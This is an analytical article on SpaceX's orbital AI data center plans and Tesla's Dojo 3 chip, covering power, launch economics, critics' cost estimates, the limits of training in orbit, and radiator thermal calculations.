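A data center also needs much more generating capacity than its computers use. For Memphis, Musk added 40% for cooling on the hottest days, then another 20% to 25% to keep the site running while some generators are out of service. Together these raise the requirement by about 70%. He estimates that a gigawatt of generating capacity supports about 330,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

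The United States has enough land for solar power on a very large scale. Patel calculated that an average output of one terawatt, twice what the country uses, would take four terawatts of solar panels and 1% of its land, an area about a third the size of Nevada. Musk did not dispute the figures but replied that the permits would be hard to get.

This part of the argument is therefore about politics and industrial capacity. Musk is betting that governments will be too slow to cut tariffs and speed up permits, and that the casting companies will be too slow to expand. SpaceX also lists freedom from zoning rules among the advantages of orbit, according to Notebookcheck. Satellites still need permission, but from a few federal agencies rather than many local ones. SpaceNews' *SpaceX offers details on orbital data center satellites* reports that the company applied to the Federal Communications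 Commission in late January 2026 for up to a million satellites. SpaceX also needs licenses from the Federal Aviation Administration to fly its Starship rocket.

SpaceX's construction plans help show how hard the limit on the ground is. On the earnings call of 20 October 2026, Musk repeated that power, cooling and infrastructure hold AI back more than chips do, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). But he also expected SpaceX to have 2.5 to 3 gigawatts of computing on the ground by the end of the year, and was fairly confident of adding ten more in 2027. The company plans to build 20 gigawatts of power and cooling to leave a margin. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reported that SpaceX would roughly double its capital spending in the fourth quarter, to between $35 billion and $40 billion.

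In February Musk had told Patel, "you won't be able to scale on the ground. You just won't." That is consistent with the October plans only if the limit on the ground is above ten gigawatts a year. SpaceX would then be unlikely to reach that limit before its first AI satellites fly.

On SpaceX's second-quarter call in August, Musk had also named a different limiting factor, memory, because output was growing by about 20% a year and demand by 200% (SpaceX (2026)). Moving computers to orbit would not ease a memory shortage, and D3, which uses stacks of HBM, would compete for the same supply.

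### Almost continuous sunlight

Musk told Patel that a solar panel produces "about five times" as much power in space as on the ground, which is about right. Above the atmosphere, a panel facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts per square meter. On the ground it receives about 1,000 at noon under a clear sky, but night, clouds and a low Sun reduce the average to around 250 in a good location. The panel in space therefore receives about 5.4 times as much sunlight.

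To get that much sunlight, the satellite has to stay out of Earth's shadow. SpaceX plans to use a sun-synchronous orbit, which passes close to the poles. Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the bulge's gravity slowly turns the plane of the orbit. At the right height and tilt, the plane turns exactly once a year, so it keeps the same angle to the Sun. If the orbit also follows the line between day and night, the satellite is in sunlight almost all the time.

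At the planned altitude of 600 kilometers, the satellite is in constant sunlight except for about three months a year, around one of the solstices, when it spends up to 20 minutes of each 97-minute orbit in Earth's shadow. Musk's statement that you "don't need batteries" in space is therefore nearly true. The satellite needs a small battery, or it has to pause its computers while in shadow. It could also avoid the shadow by flying higher, as Musk pointed out.

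Solar power in orbit would save roughly $2.4 billion per gigawatt on panels and batteries, less than the physics suggests. Musk put the price of Chinese solar cells at 25 to 30 cents a watt. Supplying a gigawatt around the clock on the ground takes four gigawatts of panels, which would cost about $1.1 billion. Batteries to cover 15 hours without sun would add $1.5 billion at an illustrative $100 per kilowatt-hour. In orbit, the panels would cost about $0.2 billion at the same price per watt, and Musk expects them to be cheaper still because they need little glass or framing.

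SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI computing in the second quarter of 2026 and added 0.4 gigawatts, which suggests a total cost of about $40 billion per gigawatt. This estimate is crude, since some of the money surely went on equipment that was not yet running. Even so, the saving from solar power is only about 6% of that cost, and SpaceX would still have to pay for the launch. Patel's objection was a good one, and cheap solar power is not enough to overcome it.

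SpaceX also expects computing in orbit to cut the power overhead for cooling by a factor of ten, because a satellite radiates its heat into space without chillers, cooling towers or fans.

### Cheap launch

Cheap access to orbit depends mainly on Starship. SpaceX discards Falcon 9's upper stage on every flight, but both stages of Starship are supposed to return to the launch tower and fly again, so that a launch costs little more than fuel and operations. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, said in August that the company aims for Starship to carry four times Falcon 9's payload and cut launch costs tenfold.

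Musk said on the same call that the Falcon rockets deliver about 2,500 tons to orbit a year, and that he wanted Starship to deliver more than a million and probably, eventually, ten million. AI satellites need capacity on that scale. SpaceX's first design provides 70 kilowatts per ton, so a gigawatt of satellites would weigh about 14,000 tons, or almost six years of Falcon launches.

Starship's 14th flight, at the end of September 2026, was the first to enter orbit, and it deployed working Starlink satellites. Musk said in October that SpaceX would try to recover both stages on the next flight, which he expected in November, and put the chance of success above 50%. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, hoped to refly an upper stage early in 2027.

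The launch schedule has become less ambitious, however. In August Musk thought that in a year SpaceX would "probably" be flying Starship at least once a day. In October he expected one launch a week at some point in the first half of 2027 and two a week in the second half, possibly more by the end of the year. Patel had estimated that 100 gigawatts would take about 10,000 launches, and Musk agreed. At about 100 launches per gigawatt, two launches a week could put up about one gigawatt a year if they carried nothing else.

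The argument about price therefore rests on reusing all of Starship, and when Musk made it, SpaceX had reflown boosters but never an upper stage. An outside cost model by SemiAnalysis gives the argument some support, since it shows that orbital data centers could be only about 30% more expensive than those on Earth by the early 2030s. In the model's main scenario, Earth still has plenty of capacity, so nobody has to build in space. In its "Elon Musk scenario," annual additions of data center capacity on Earth peak in 2028 and stay low for decades while chip production keeps growing. Orbit then becomes the only place left for the chips, and a 30% premium matters much less. The scenarios differ in the permits and power plants available on Earth.

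### The Starmind program

SpaceX's orbital computing program, Starmind, aims to use solar energy in space for "low-cost, high-performance AI compute for Earth," according to the company's *Starmind* web page. Each satellite would carry its own computer and send its results by laser to the Starlink internet satellites, which would pass them to the ground. The first design, AI1, has a wingspan of 70 meters and about as much computing power as one rack of servers.

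SpaceX is building a factory called Gigasat in Bastrop, Texas, to make these satellites. The company plans to produce and deploy thousands of them "starting as soon as late 2027." Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* adds a target of one gigawatt by the end of 2027, with a tenfold increase every year after that. The headline describes the gigawatt as an annual rate, but the text describes it as capacity in orbit by that date. A gigawatt in orbit would take more than 8,000 satellites, while a factory could reach the annual rate in December 2027 after building only a few hundred.

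Only the annual rate fits what Musk said later. In August he wrote on X that a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 computer adapted for space would launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, "with significant scale in 2028," as quoted by OODA Loop. Techstrong IT described this as faster than an earlier plan for 2028. But Notebookcheck had reported that the first AI1 prototypes would fly in early 2027, so either SpaceX will fly prototypes with other hardware first or that date has slipped. In October Shotwell said only that Starmind launches would begin in 2027.

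### Gigawatts per year and Dojo 3

Musk has assigned Tesla's chips to different stages of this expansion. After SpaceX filed its application for a million satellites, he was asked how they would handle training. He answered that the AI5 and AI6 would be fine "at the low GW/year scale," that AI7/Dojo3 was for more than 10 gigawatts a year, and that AI8/Dojo4 was for more than 100, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Next AI Chips Are Being Built for Space, Musk Says*.

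"Gigawatts per year" means the electrical capacity of the computers that SpaceX launches in one year. At ten gigawatts a year, SpaceX would have 30 gigawatts in orbit after three years, less whatever had failed or come down. Patel put all the world's AI computing at 20 to 25 gigawatts in early 2026, so one year of launches at the Dojo 3 rate would add 40 to 50 percent to that total.

A gigawatt in orbit would also power more chips than a gigawatt of generation on the ground, if the orbital figure covers only the computers. A rack of 72 GB300 chips is rated at 140 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would power about 510,000 chips. Musk said a gigawatt of generation in Memphis supports 330,000.

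The table combines his targets with Patel's launch estimate and the Gigasat plan, which is taken to mean an annual rate of one gigawatt at the end of 2027, growing tenfold each year. The dates are therefore inferred, and neither Tesla nor SpaceX has announced them for these chips.

| Chip | Musk's target per year | Starship launches per year | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI5, AI6 | a few gigawatts | a few hundred | during 2028 |
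| AI7/Dojo 3 | more than 10 gigawatts | more than 1,000 | end of 2028 |
| AI8/Dojo 4 | more than 100 gigawatts | more than 10,000 | end of 2029 |

On this schedule, SpaceX would need Dojo 3 in large numbers about two years after the November roadmap, which gave no date for the chip. Musk gave Patel a more cautious prediction of a few hundred gigawatts a year by early 2031.

A higher target does not obviously require a newer chip, because the target is in gigawatts, which measure power rather than computing speed. If Dojo 3 did twice as many calculations per watt as the AI6, ten gigawatts of it would do twice the work, but SpaceX would still have launched ten gigawatts. Perhaps Musk matched each chip to the launch rate he expected by the time it was ready.

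A better reason to design a chip for space would be to save mass, since it could allow smaller panels and radiators. If the chip tolerated more heat, the radiators could run at 80°C instead of 60°C and need about a fifth less area, because the heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A chip that withstands radiation also needs less shielding. For a company launching a hundred thousand tons of satellites a year, even a small saving on each is worth the cost of a special chip, while an existing chip will do for the first few hundred satellites. This would explain the sequence of Musk's chips well, but D3's memory weakens the explanation, because HBM limits how hot the package can run.

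Musk has emphasized supply more. He called the processors the "missing ingredient" in the constellation, SpaceNews reported, and said SpaceX had to build Terafab, the chip factory it plans with Tesla, because it would not have enough of them otherwise. Terafab's website lists the AI5 and AI6 for cars and robots and includes the line "D3 Powering Space." This is clearer evidence that the chip is intended for space than the accounts of the November slides.

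SpaceX does not need Dojo 3 to begin, though. The first satellites will use Nvidia's hardware, and Johnsen expects later versions to use radiation-hardened chips from Terafab, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). He did not name D3, but his remark supports the reports of a hardened Dojo 3 better than the roadmap did. The satellite's compute section is interchangeable, so SpaceX can switch suppliers or stay with Nvidia.

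### Other companies' plans

Several other companies want to compute in orbit, and most share Musk's argument about sunlight. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a research project for groups of solar-powered satellites that carry Google's AI chips and exchange data by laser. Google planned to launch two prototypes with the satellite company Planet by early 2027. It estimated that a solar panel in the right orbit could produce up to eight times as much energy as on the ground, but it did not expect launch to become cheap enough until the mid-2030s.

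Starcloud, an American startup, launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 in November 2025. Its reasons are close to Musk's: cheap solar power, cooling without water, and no wait for permits on the ground. Jeff Bezos, who founded the rocket company Blue Origin, predicted in October 2025 that large training clusters would move to space because sunlight there is uninterrupted, in more than ten years but no more than twenty. Google and Bezos agree with Musk about the physics, but their estimates of when computing in orbit will be cheap enough differ from his by years.

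In China, the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of their Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025. Their main reason is that satellites that photograph Earth collect far more data than they can send down, so it helps to process the images in orbit and transmit only the results. This works with small computers and doesn't depend on cheap launch or a power shortage on the ground. Musk excluded China, where electricity output is growing fast, from his argument about electricity.

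## The case against the plan

Critics argue that computing in orbit will cost more than on the ground for many years, that orbit is a poor place for training, and that Tesla's announcements are weak evidence for a real Dojo 3. These claims often get mixed up, but any one of them could be right without the others. Most critics are talking about SpaceX's satellites in general, and few mention Dojo.

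### The price of computing in orbit

Google has shown that a data center chip can work in orbit. Its first Suncatcher satellite went up on a SpaceX rocket on 1 October 2026 and has since used one of its AI chips to write a haiku, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*. The satellite carries four chips but has only about a kilowatt of solar power, enough to run one chip for about 20 minutes at a time. On launch day, project leader Travis Beals told NPR he did not expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than on the ground within five years.

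A few weeks later, Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy, said an orbital data center could cost up to 100 times as much as one on the ground. She argued that the United States has enough power and that the real delays come from permits and the studies utilities do before connecting a site. "Let's explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial," she said. Google's options include paying for grid upgrades in advance and no longer asking local governments to sign nondisclosure agreements.

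Musk also blames permits, so he and Corio disagree mainly about whether it is easier to get them or to run the chips in space. Corio attributes much of the local opposition to inexperienced developers, but TechRadar points out that established companies such as Oracle have faced it too.

The factor of 100 is hard to believe. Short seller Jim Chanos took it to mean $5 trillion per gigawatt. At the Falcon 9's public price of about $3,400 a kilogram, launching a gigawatt of SpaceX's AI1 satellites would cost nearly $50 billion, which would roughly double the price of a data center. Building the satellites would have to account for almost all the rest of the $5 trillion. Still, Google's parent company, Alphabet, held 6.11% of SpaceX at the end of 2025, so Corio was not simply defending her employer's interests.

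Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made a more careful estimate in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Turyshev started from a cost of $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt for infrastructure on the ground and assumed that a satellite weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt. To match that cost, an operator could spend at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch the satellite, well below the Falcon 9's price for launch alone. SpaceX plans a lighter satellite, at about 14 kilograms per kilowatt, which would raise the limit to between $700 and $2,800 per kilogram.

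In later work, Turyshev assumes a launch price of only $100 a kilogram and still finds that data centers in orbit would cost 19% to 29% more than those on the ground (Tomaswick 2026, *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*). The two would cost the same only if electricity on the ground rose to about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times the industrial price in Texas.

Chips become obsolete faster than solar panels, so Turyshev considers replacing only the computers every four years and keeping the rest of the satellite. This cuts the mass to launch by 43%, but the cost of computing by only 10%, because new processors and memory are so expensive. Replacing the computers for one gigawatt would still take 12,000 tons of cargo a year, or 2.3 Starship flights a week. Musk expects two flights a week in late 2027, for all purposes. A complete gigawatt of AI1 satellites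 would weigh only slightly more than 12,000 tons, so Turyshev is again assuming much heavier hardware than SpaceX.

Other engineers emphasize power and heat. Josep Miquel Jornet, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Northeastern University, told Fortune (2026) that satellites would need large batteries to keep the chips' power steady, and that a vacuum has nothing to carry heat away. Tomaswick (2026) reported in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* that Turyshev also thinks such constraints put orbital AI a long way off. But bigger batteries and radiators would solve both problems by adding mass, so this is largely an argument about cost as well. According to Fortune (2026), Deutsche Bank's analysts concluded in January that the difficulties were more about engineering than physics.

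Musk answers the engineering objections by saying that SpaceX has already developed much of the needed technology for Starlink. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) quotes him calling the AI satellite "much simpler than a Starlink satellite" because it does not need the complicated antennas.

Some of the plan's harms would fall on other people. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) points out that Musk's comparison leaves out the harm to astronomy and to the upper atmosphere. Satellites burn up at the end of their lives and leave aluminum oxide particles behind. In one simulation, 10,000 tons of reentering satellites a year changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by about 1.5°C. Musk wants to launch at least a hundred times that mass every year.

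Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI and a competitor of Musk, mainly objects to the timing. In February he called data centers in space "ridiculous" in "the current landscape," citing launch costs and maintenance, but added that the idea would make sense someday, according to Fox Business' *Altman calls Musk's space data center plans 'ridiculous'*. He had considered buying the rocket company Stoke Space to put data centers in orbit.

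Musk does not appear to have answered Corio or Turyshev directly. His general answer on cost is Starship, and some independent research supports it. The research organization Forethought found in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) that computing in orbit could match the cost of computing on the ground at a launch price of about $100 a kilogram. At that price, its model puts the cost in orbit about 7% below that of a data center connected to the grid, while Turyshev puts it well above. Forethought also found cooling manageable, at 2% to 5% of the total cost, although nobody has yet deployed radiators of the kind it assumes at this scale. It expects orbital data centers to become competitive within three to five years if Starship stays on track, but to provide little of the world's computing before 2030.

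In the same model, a company that cannot get a grid connection could build a site on the ground with its own power and full battery backup for about 13% more than a grid-connected site. Orbit would cost 28% more than the connected site at a launch price of $250 a kilogram. So until launch becomes very cheap, building off the grid is the better way around a power shortage, provided the company can get the land, permits and equipment.

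Сизов (2026), in *Альтман і Маск полаялися в соцмережах через космічні ЦОДи*, argued in July that regular reuse of Starship was probably years away even if SpaceX soon recovered both stages, and that the company's work for NASA and Starlink would probably come first. Philip Johnston, the chief executive of Starcloud, which sells orbital computing, said in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings* that each additional unit in space gets cheaper as satellite production grows and Starship flies more often, until building on Earth makes no sense. His argument assumes that Starship's price will fall as planned.

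### Inference in orbit, training on the ground

Kees van Berkel, of the Technical University of Eindhoven, thinks inference in orbit looks promising. A satellite with about as much computing power as a rack of servers could soon hold a large language model and answer requests by itself. It would hardly need to communicate with other satellites.

Training one of the largest models, by contrast, takes thousands of racks that combine their updates to the model after every round. Van Berkel compared 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites, each connected by laser to its nearest neighbors at current Starlink speeds. He estimated how much data per second could pass between the two halves of each network. The figure was roughly 3,000 to 13,000 times lower in orbit, depending on how the satellites were arranged. The satellites' chips would spend most of their time waiting for data, and training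 would cost more than 100 times as much as on the ground.

Van Berkel calls this a rough indication from a crude model, but he concludes that training the largest models competitively in orbit is not credible within two to three years, and that even ten years "appears optimistic."

Chips that fail in orbit also can't be repaired, and they waste some of the power and cooling hardware launched with them. Forethought assumes that an orbital data center would lose 9% of its computing power a year to failures. If a whole satellite fails during training, the others must take over its work and route their data around the gap. Forethought is otherwise fairly favorable to computing in orbit, but it expects the slow links between satellites to limit orbital data centers to inference, at least at first.

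None of this work discusses Dojo 3, but if it is right, Tesla plans to put its chips in the wrong places. According to EconoTimes, Tesla will use the AI5, which it designed mainly for inference, in its training clusters on the ground. Dojo 3, which Tesla describes as a training accelerator, would go to orbit. Van Berkel also rules out radiation-hardened chips for affordable AI computing because they cost more, run more slowly and lag several manufacturing generations behind, which would put a hardened Dojo 3 at a disadvantage. He prefers ordinary chips with shielding and error correction, and Google's tests of its own chip in a proton beam support that approach.

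Musk and SpaceX do not appear to have answered the objection about links. When asked how SpaceX's satellites would handle training, Musk named a Tesla chip for each launch rate. But a faster chip does not help if it is waiting for data, and it may make the problem worse, because it finishes its share of each round sooner and then waits longer.

Starcloud took the opposite view to van Berkel in a 2024 white paper, *Why we should train AI in space*. Van Berkel discusses several possible solutions. Google has proposed laser links that would carry 100 times as much data as the ones he assumed. An operator could also launch extra satellites to act as network switches, like those in a data center. A new training method that needed less communication would help, but he sees no obvious candidate. Putting more computing power into each satellite would not help, because a network of fewer satellites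 has fewer links.

His calculation is for a model with a trillion parameters spread over thousands of satellites. A single satellite could still train a small model, and Tesla could use Dojo 3 for inference. Either would be a reasonable use of the chip, but much less ambitious than the large-scale training Dojo was originally meant for.

### Doubts about the product and the motive

In January, Haye Kesteloo, who edits the electric-vehicle news site EVXL, called Dojo 3 "a SpaceX play disguised as a Tesla announcement" in *Tesla Revives Dojo3 for Space* (2026). SpaceX was then preparing to sell shares to the public, partly to pay for data centers in orbit. Tesla had closed Dojo only five months earlier, after missing its targets, and many of the engineers who knew the system best had left. New York State had negotiated an extension of Tesla's lease in Buffalo expecting a $500 million investment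 in Dojo, and officials there learned of the closure from Musk's social media posts.

Tesla's cars run on its own chips, and the first Dojo trained networks for them, so Kesteloo went too far in concluding that Tesla's chip ambitions exist "primarily as narrative rather than production reality." But Tesla's record gives little reason to trust its promises about when a Dojo machine will arrive or how large it will be. Dojo 3 may also arrive well after SpaceX's planned expansion has begun, because 凤凰网 expects the AI6 only in 2029 or 2030, and the order of Musk's January list suggests that Dojo 3 will come after it.

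There is good evidence that orbital computing matters to SpaceX's share price. The company published details of its AI1 satellite in June, in the week its shares began trading. The Nightly (2026) wrote that SpaceX's $1.8 trillion valuation already included expectations for data centers in space. In its filing for the share sale, SpaceX was much more cautious than Musk, warning of "unproven technologies" and saying that the orbital data centers might never become commercially viable.

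In July, Altman accused Musk of selling investors on near-term space data centers. Musk had just accused him of fraud, and their companies had launched competing AI models a day apart, according to *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Musk replied that the data centers would start flying the next year, as 鲍 reported in *苹果起诉OpenAI，马斯克“他就是个大骗子”，Altman“你才是吹太空数据中心的那个人*. That could happen even if Dojo 3 is never built, because the first satellites are supposed to carry Nvidia's chips.

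A second conflict of interest concerns Tesla's shareholders. Musk controls about 82% of the votes at SpaceX and also runs Tesla, so he influences both sides of any deal between them. *‘Tap dancing through a minefield’* (Occhino, 2026) describes an earlier case. In November 2025, a nonbinding proposal for Tesla to invest in xAI failed because Tesla's rules counted abstentions as votes against. Two months later, Tesla announced a $2 billion investment in xAI anyway, and SpaceX took over xAI in February.

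In October 2026, Musk said that independent directors of Tesla and SpaceX were exploring a merger. Dow argued in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (2026) that a merger would reduce the holdings of every shareholder except Musk. The Business Times (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla* that, according to legal experts, shareholders who objected could do little about it. The plan to put a Tesla chip in SpaceX's satellites would make a merger look more sensible, even if Tesla never builds the chip.

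Musk says he cannot take part in the merger talks because he is a "conflicted party." *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion* (Rao and Hoffman, 2026) reports that he has also given closer cooperation on chip design, robotics and software as a business reason for a merger. Dojo 3 would be an obvious example of this cooperation. Musk does not appear to have answered Kesteloo, who conceded that some of Musk's far-fetched projects, including reusable rockets and Starlink, had worked.

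The conflict of interest is real, but it is weak evidence about the November roadmap. The slides appeared 17 days after Musk confirmed the merger talks, and no named critic seems to have connected the two. Musk's companies were raising money or discussing mergers for much of 2026, so almost any announcement would have coincided with one or the other. Tesla also gave no performance figure for Dojo 3, which would be odd if it meant the slides to impress investors.

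### Four disputed questions

Motives are hard to establish from outside. The two sides also disagree on four questions that engineering and accounts can answer:

- Heat and power: can a satellite keep its computers running and shed their heat while staying as light as SpaceX plans?
- Cost: how cheap must launches and satellites become before orbit can compete with the ground, and when could SpaceX get there?
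- Training in orbit: can satellites that nobody can repair exchange data fast enough to train a large model?
- Delivery: can Tesla produce Dojo 3 in large numbers, and would SpaceX choose it over Nvidia's chips?

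## Power and cooling in orbit

Nearly all the electricity that a satellite's computers use turns into heat, so their power draw determines the size of both the solar panels and the radiators. Tesla has published no power figure for Dojo 3. The nearest available design is AI1, the first satellite of SpaceX's Starmind program. SpaceX did not present AI1 as a Dojo 3 satellite, and NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that the first generation would be based on its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin processors. But the same physics would apply to a Dojo 3 satellite, and AI1's design is detailed enough to check.

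### AI1's power figures

When Musk introduced AI1 in June 2026, he said its computers would draw 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 on average. Ian Dahl, SpaceX's director of satellite engineering, said the average came from the company's experience with xAI, according to Tech Times. Computers in a data center seldom all draw their maximum at once. The satellite would be 20 meters tall and 70 meters across, slightly more than the wingspan of a Boeing 747, with up to 110 square meters of radiator.

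On 16 July Musk raised the planned peak power to about 250 kilowatts, with help from batteries, so that the satellite could carry a complete Rubin rack, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Taps Nvidia Rubin GPUs for Starmind AI1 Satellite Compute*. In August, Hively (2026), in *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project*, reported an average of up to 175 kilowatts. Musk now says that the solar panels alone will supply more than 250 kilowatts, about 20% more than those of the International Space Station, according to Jin (2026), in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*.

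| | June 2026 | July to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak power for computing | 150 kW | about 250 kW, with batteries |
| Average power for computing | 120 kW | 160 to 210 kW |
| Solar panels | 150 kW | more than 250 kW |
| Wingspan | 70 m | more than 75 m |
| Radiator | up to 110 m² | not given |

SpaceX's Starmind page still listed 150 and 120 kilowatts in August. The June figures are also the only set that includes a radiator, so it makes sense to test them first.

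### Why a vacuum insulates

On the ground, a hot chip passes its heat to metal, and the metal passes it to air or water, which carries it away. A satellite is surrounded by vacuum, so there is no air or water outside to take the heat. A vacuum flask keeps coffee hot for the same reason. Space is cold in the sense that very little radiation comes from it, but it does not draw heat out of an object as cold air or water would.

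The satellite can lose heat only as infrared light, which every warm surface emits. AI1 would pump a liquid past the chips to pick up their heat, then through a large folding panel that radiates the heat away. TechSpot considers ammonia a more likely coolant than water. Ammonia stays liquid down to -78°C, which helps when the computers are off but the radiator keeps losing heat. But at 70°C, ammonia must be kept at about 33 times atmospheric pressure to remain liquid, so the pipes have to be strong. If the ammonia warms by 10°C as it passes the chips, the pumps have to move about three kilograms a second to carry 150 kilowatts of heat.

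### How hot the radiator gets

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

- P is the radiated power in watts.
- ε (epsilon) is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates, from 0 to 1. A good radiator coating reaches about 0.9.
- σ (sigma) is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.
- A is the radiating area in square meters. A flat panel has two faces, and both count if both can radiate into space.
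- T is the surface temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.

Suppose AI1's radiator has an emissivity of 0.9 and has to shed 150 kilowatts, and ignore any heat it receives from the Sun and Earth. If both faces radiate, A is 220 square meters:

T⁴ = 150,000 / (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 220) ≈ 1.34 × 10¹⁰

T is then about 340 kelvins, or 67°C. If only one face radiates, A is 110 square meters and T rises to about 404 kelvins, or 131°C. Running electronics with a radiator at 67°C is somewhat difficult but possible. At 131°C, the coolant would be hotter than almost any computer chip is allowed to get.

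According to Tech Times, SpaceX designed the radiator for about 1,400 watts per square meter and will keep it "knife-edge to the sun," so that both faces radiate and only the thin edge receives direct sunlight. The 1,400 watts is the total for both faces, so each face has to radiate 700 watts per square meter, which requires a temperature of about 69°C. At that total rate, 110 square meters of radiator would shed 154 kilowatts, almost exactly AI1's original peak.

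The edge-on position matters because sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter. Even with a white coating that absorbs only a fifth of that, the panel would take in 30 kilowatts if it faced the Sun squarely, but less than three if it were five degrees off edge-on. White coatings also darken after years of ultraviolet light, so a poorly aimed radiator would absorb more heat as it aged.

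A satellite 600 kilometers up can't avoid Earth's heat in the same way, because the planet fills much of its view. Earth emits an average of about 240 watts of infrared light per square meter, and a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. AI1's radiator would absorb roughly 12 kilowatts if it were also edge-on to Earth, or 20 if one face pointed straight down. To shed this heat too, the radiator would have to run about 6 to 11°C hotter at full load. The warm backs of the solar panels would add a little more heat.

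The chips are hotter than the radiator, because heat flows only from warm to cool. The temperature drops between the chip and the liquid coolant, and again between the coolant and the radiator's surface, which is cooler between the coolant pipes than next to them. SpaceX has not published either difference, so the table assumes 20 to 30°C for the first and 5 to 10°C for the second.

| Temperature | 120 kW (average) | 150 kW (peak) |
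|---|---|---|
| Radiator, ignoring outside heat | 48°C | 67°C |
| Radiator, with heat from Earth | 56 to 61°C | 73 to 78°C |
| Coolant | 61 to 71°C | 78 to 88°C |
| Chips | 81 to 101°C | 98 to 118°C |

AI processors generally slow themselves down between 85 and 105°C. By this estimate, the June design works at its average load with little room to spare, and would have trouble sustaining its peak. Nvidia designed its ground-based Rubin racks to accept cooling water at up to 45°C, well below the coolant temperatures in the table. The "optimized" version for Starmind will therefore need better contact between chip and coolant, a higher temperature limit or a larger radiator.

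The current design appears to need a larger radiator. At 250 kilowatts, the original 110-square-meter radiator would have to run at 113°C, before counting any heat from Earth. SpaceX would need 183 square meters to keep it at 67°C. The satellite could handle very short peaks because its coolant and metal take time to warm up. But if 90 kilowatts more comes in than the radiator can shed, each ton of material warms by about one degree every 11 seconds, so the satellite could sustain such a peak for only a few minutes. Even at an average of 210 kilowatts, the 110-square-meter radiator would reach 97°C.

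### Hotter chips and smaller radiators

Because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, a modest increase in temperature greatly reduces the radiator area needed. The following areas are for radiating 150 kilowatts from both faces, with no heat absorbed from the surroundings.

| Radiator temperature | Panel area |
|---|---|
| 40°C | 153 m² |
| 60°C | 119 m² |
| 80°C | 94 m² |
| 100°C | 76 m² |
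| 120°C | 62 m² |

If a chip can tolerate a higher temperature, its coolant and radiator can run hotter by the same amount. Near AI1's operating point, each extra 10°C reduces the radiator area needed by about 11%. Raising the radiator's absolute temperature by a fifth, from 340 to 408 kelvins, would halve the area.

Some commentators on the Terafab plans have described D3 as such a chip, one that will run hotter than any processor on Earth so that its satellite needs less radiator area. Accounts of the November roadmap do not mention an operating temperature, so the amount of area this would save is unknown. One of the commentators' examples understates what a radiator can do. In it, a satellite sheds 100 kilowatts through a 100-square-meter radiator at 100°C, which is correct if only one face radiates. If both faces radiate, the radiator only needs to be at 41°C, which ordinary chips can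 manage.

D3's HBM would limit how hot Tesla could run the chip, because its DRAM cells lose their charge faster in the heat. The memory normally has to rewrite every cell every 32 or 64 milliseconds, and twice as often above 85°C. Rewriting uses power, and the processor cannot access the part of the memory being rewritten. Manufacturers typically rate HBM stacks for no more than about 95 to 105°C. Heat from the lowest layers also has to pass through the layers above before it reaches the cooler.

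If the memory's limit is 105°C and the temperature drops 25 to 40°C between chip and radiator, the radiator can't run hotter than 65 to 80°C. AI1's radiator already runs in that range at its original peak. Tesla could cool the memory separately with colder liquid, but the stacks sit only millimeters from the processor, and a second loop would need its own radiator with more area per watt of heat. Unless Tesla uses memory that tolerates more heat than usual, D3 would probably not save much radiator area compared with Nvidia's chips.

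The processor's transistors are switches that let a small current through even when they are off. This leakage does no useful work, and it grows quickly as the chip warms up. The extra current makes more heat, which warms the chip further.

Suppose leakage accounts for 15 of AI1's 150 kilowatts and doubles when the chips run 25°C hotter. The satellite then needs 165 kilowatts for the same amount of computing. The radiator can still shrink from 110 square meters to about 91, because each square meter emits more heat at the higher temperature. But at SpaceX's figure of 250 watts per square meter, the satellite needs another 60 square meters of solar panels to supply the extra 15 kilowatts.

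Running the chip 25°C hotter would require less radiator but more solar panel, so the benefit depends on how much each weighs. A radiator full of liquid weighs several times as much per square meter as a thin solar panel, so the 19 square meters of radiator saved might weigh about as much as the 60 square meters of panel added. In this example, Tesla would gain little or nothing. A chip that leaks less current would work better, but designers usually reduce leakage by making transistors switch more slowly. Hot chips also wear out sooner, which matters more when nobody can replace them.

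### Solar panels, shadow and batteries

The solar panels need several times as much area as the radiator. At 1,360 watts of sunlight per square meter, panels with an efficiency of 25% produce 340 watts per square meter, so 150 kilowatts takes about 440 square meters. SpaceX assumes a lower output of 250 watts per square meter, according to Kenney (2026) in *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload*. At that output, which implies an efficiency of about 18%, the 150-kilowatt array would cover 600 square meters.

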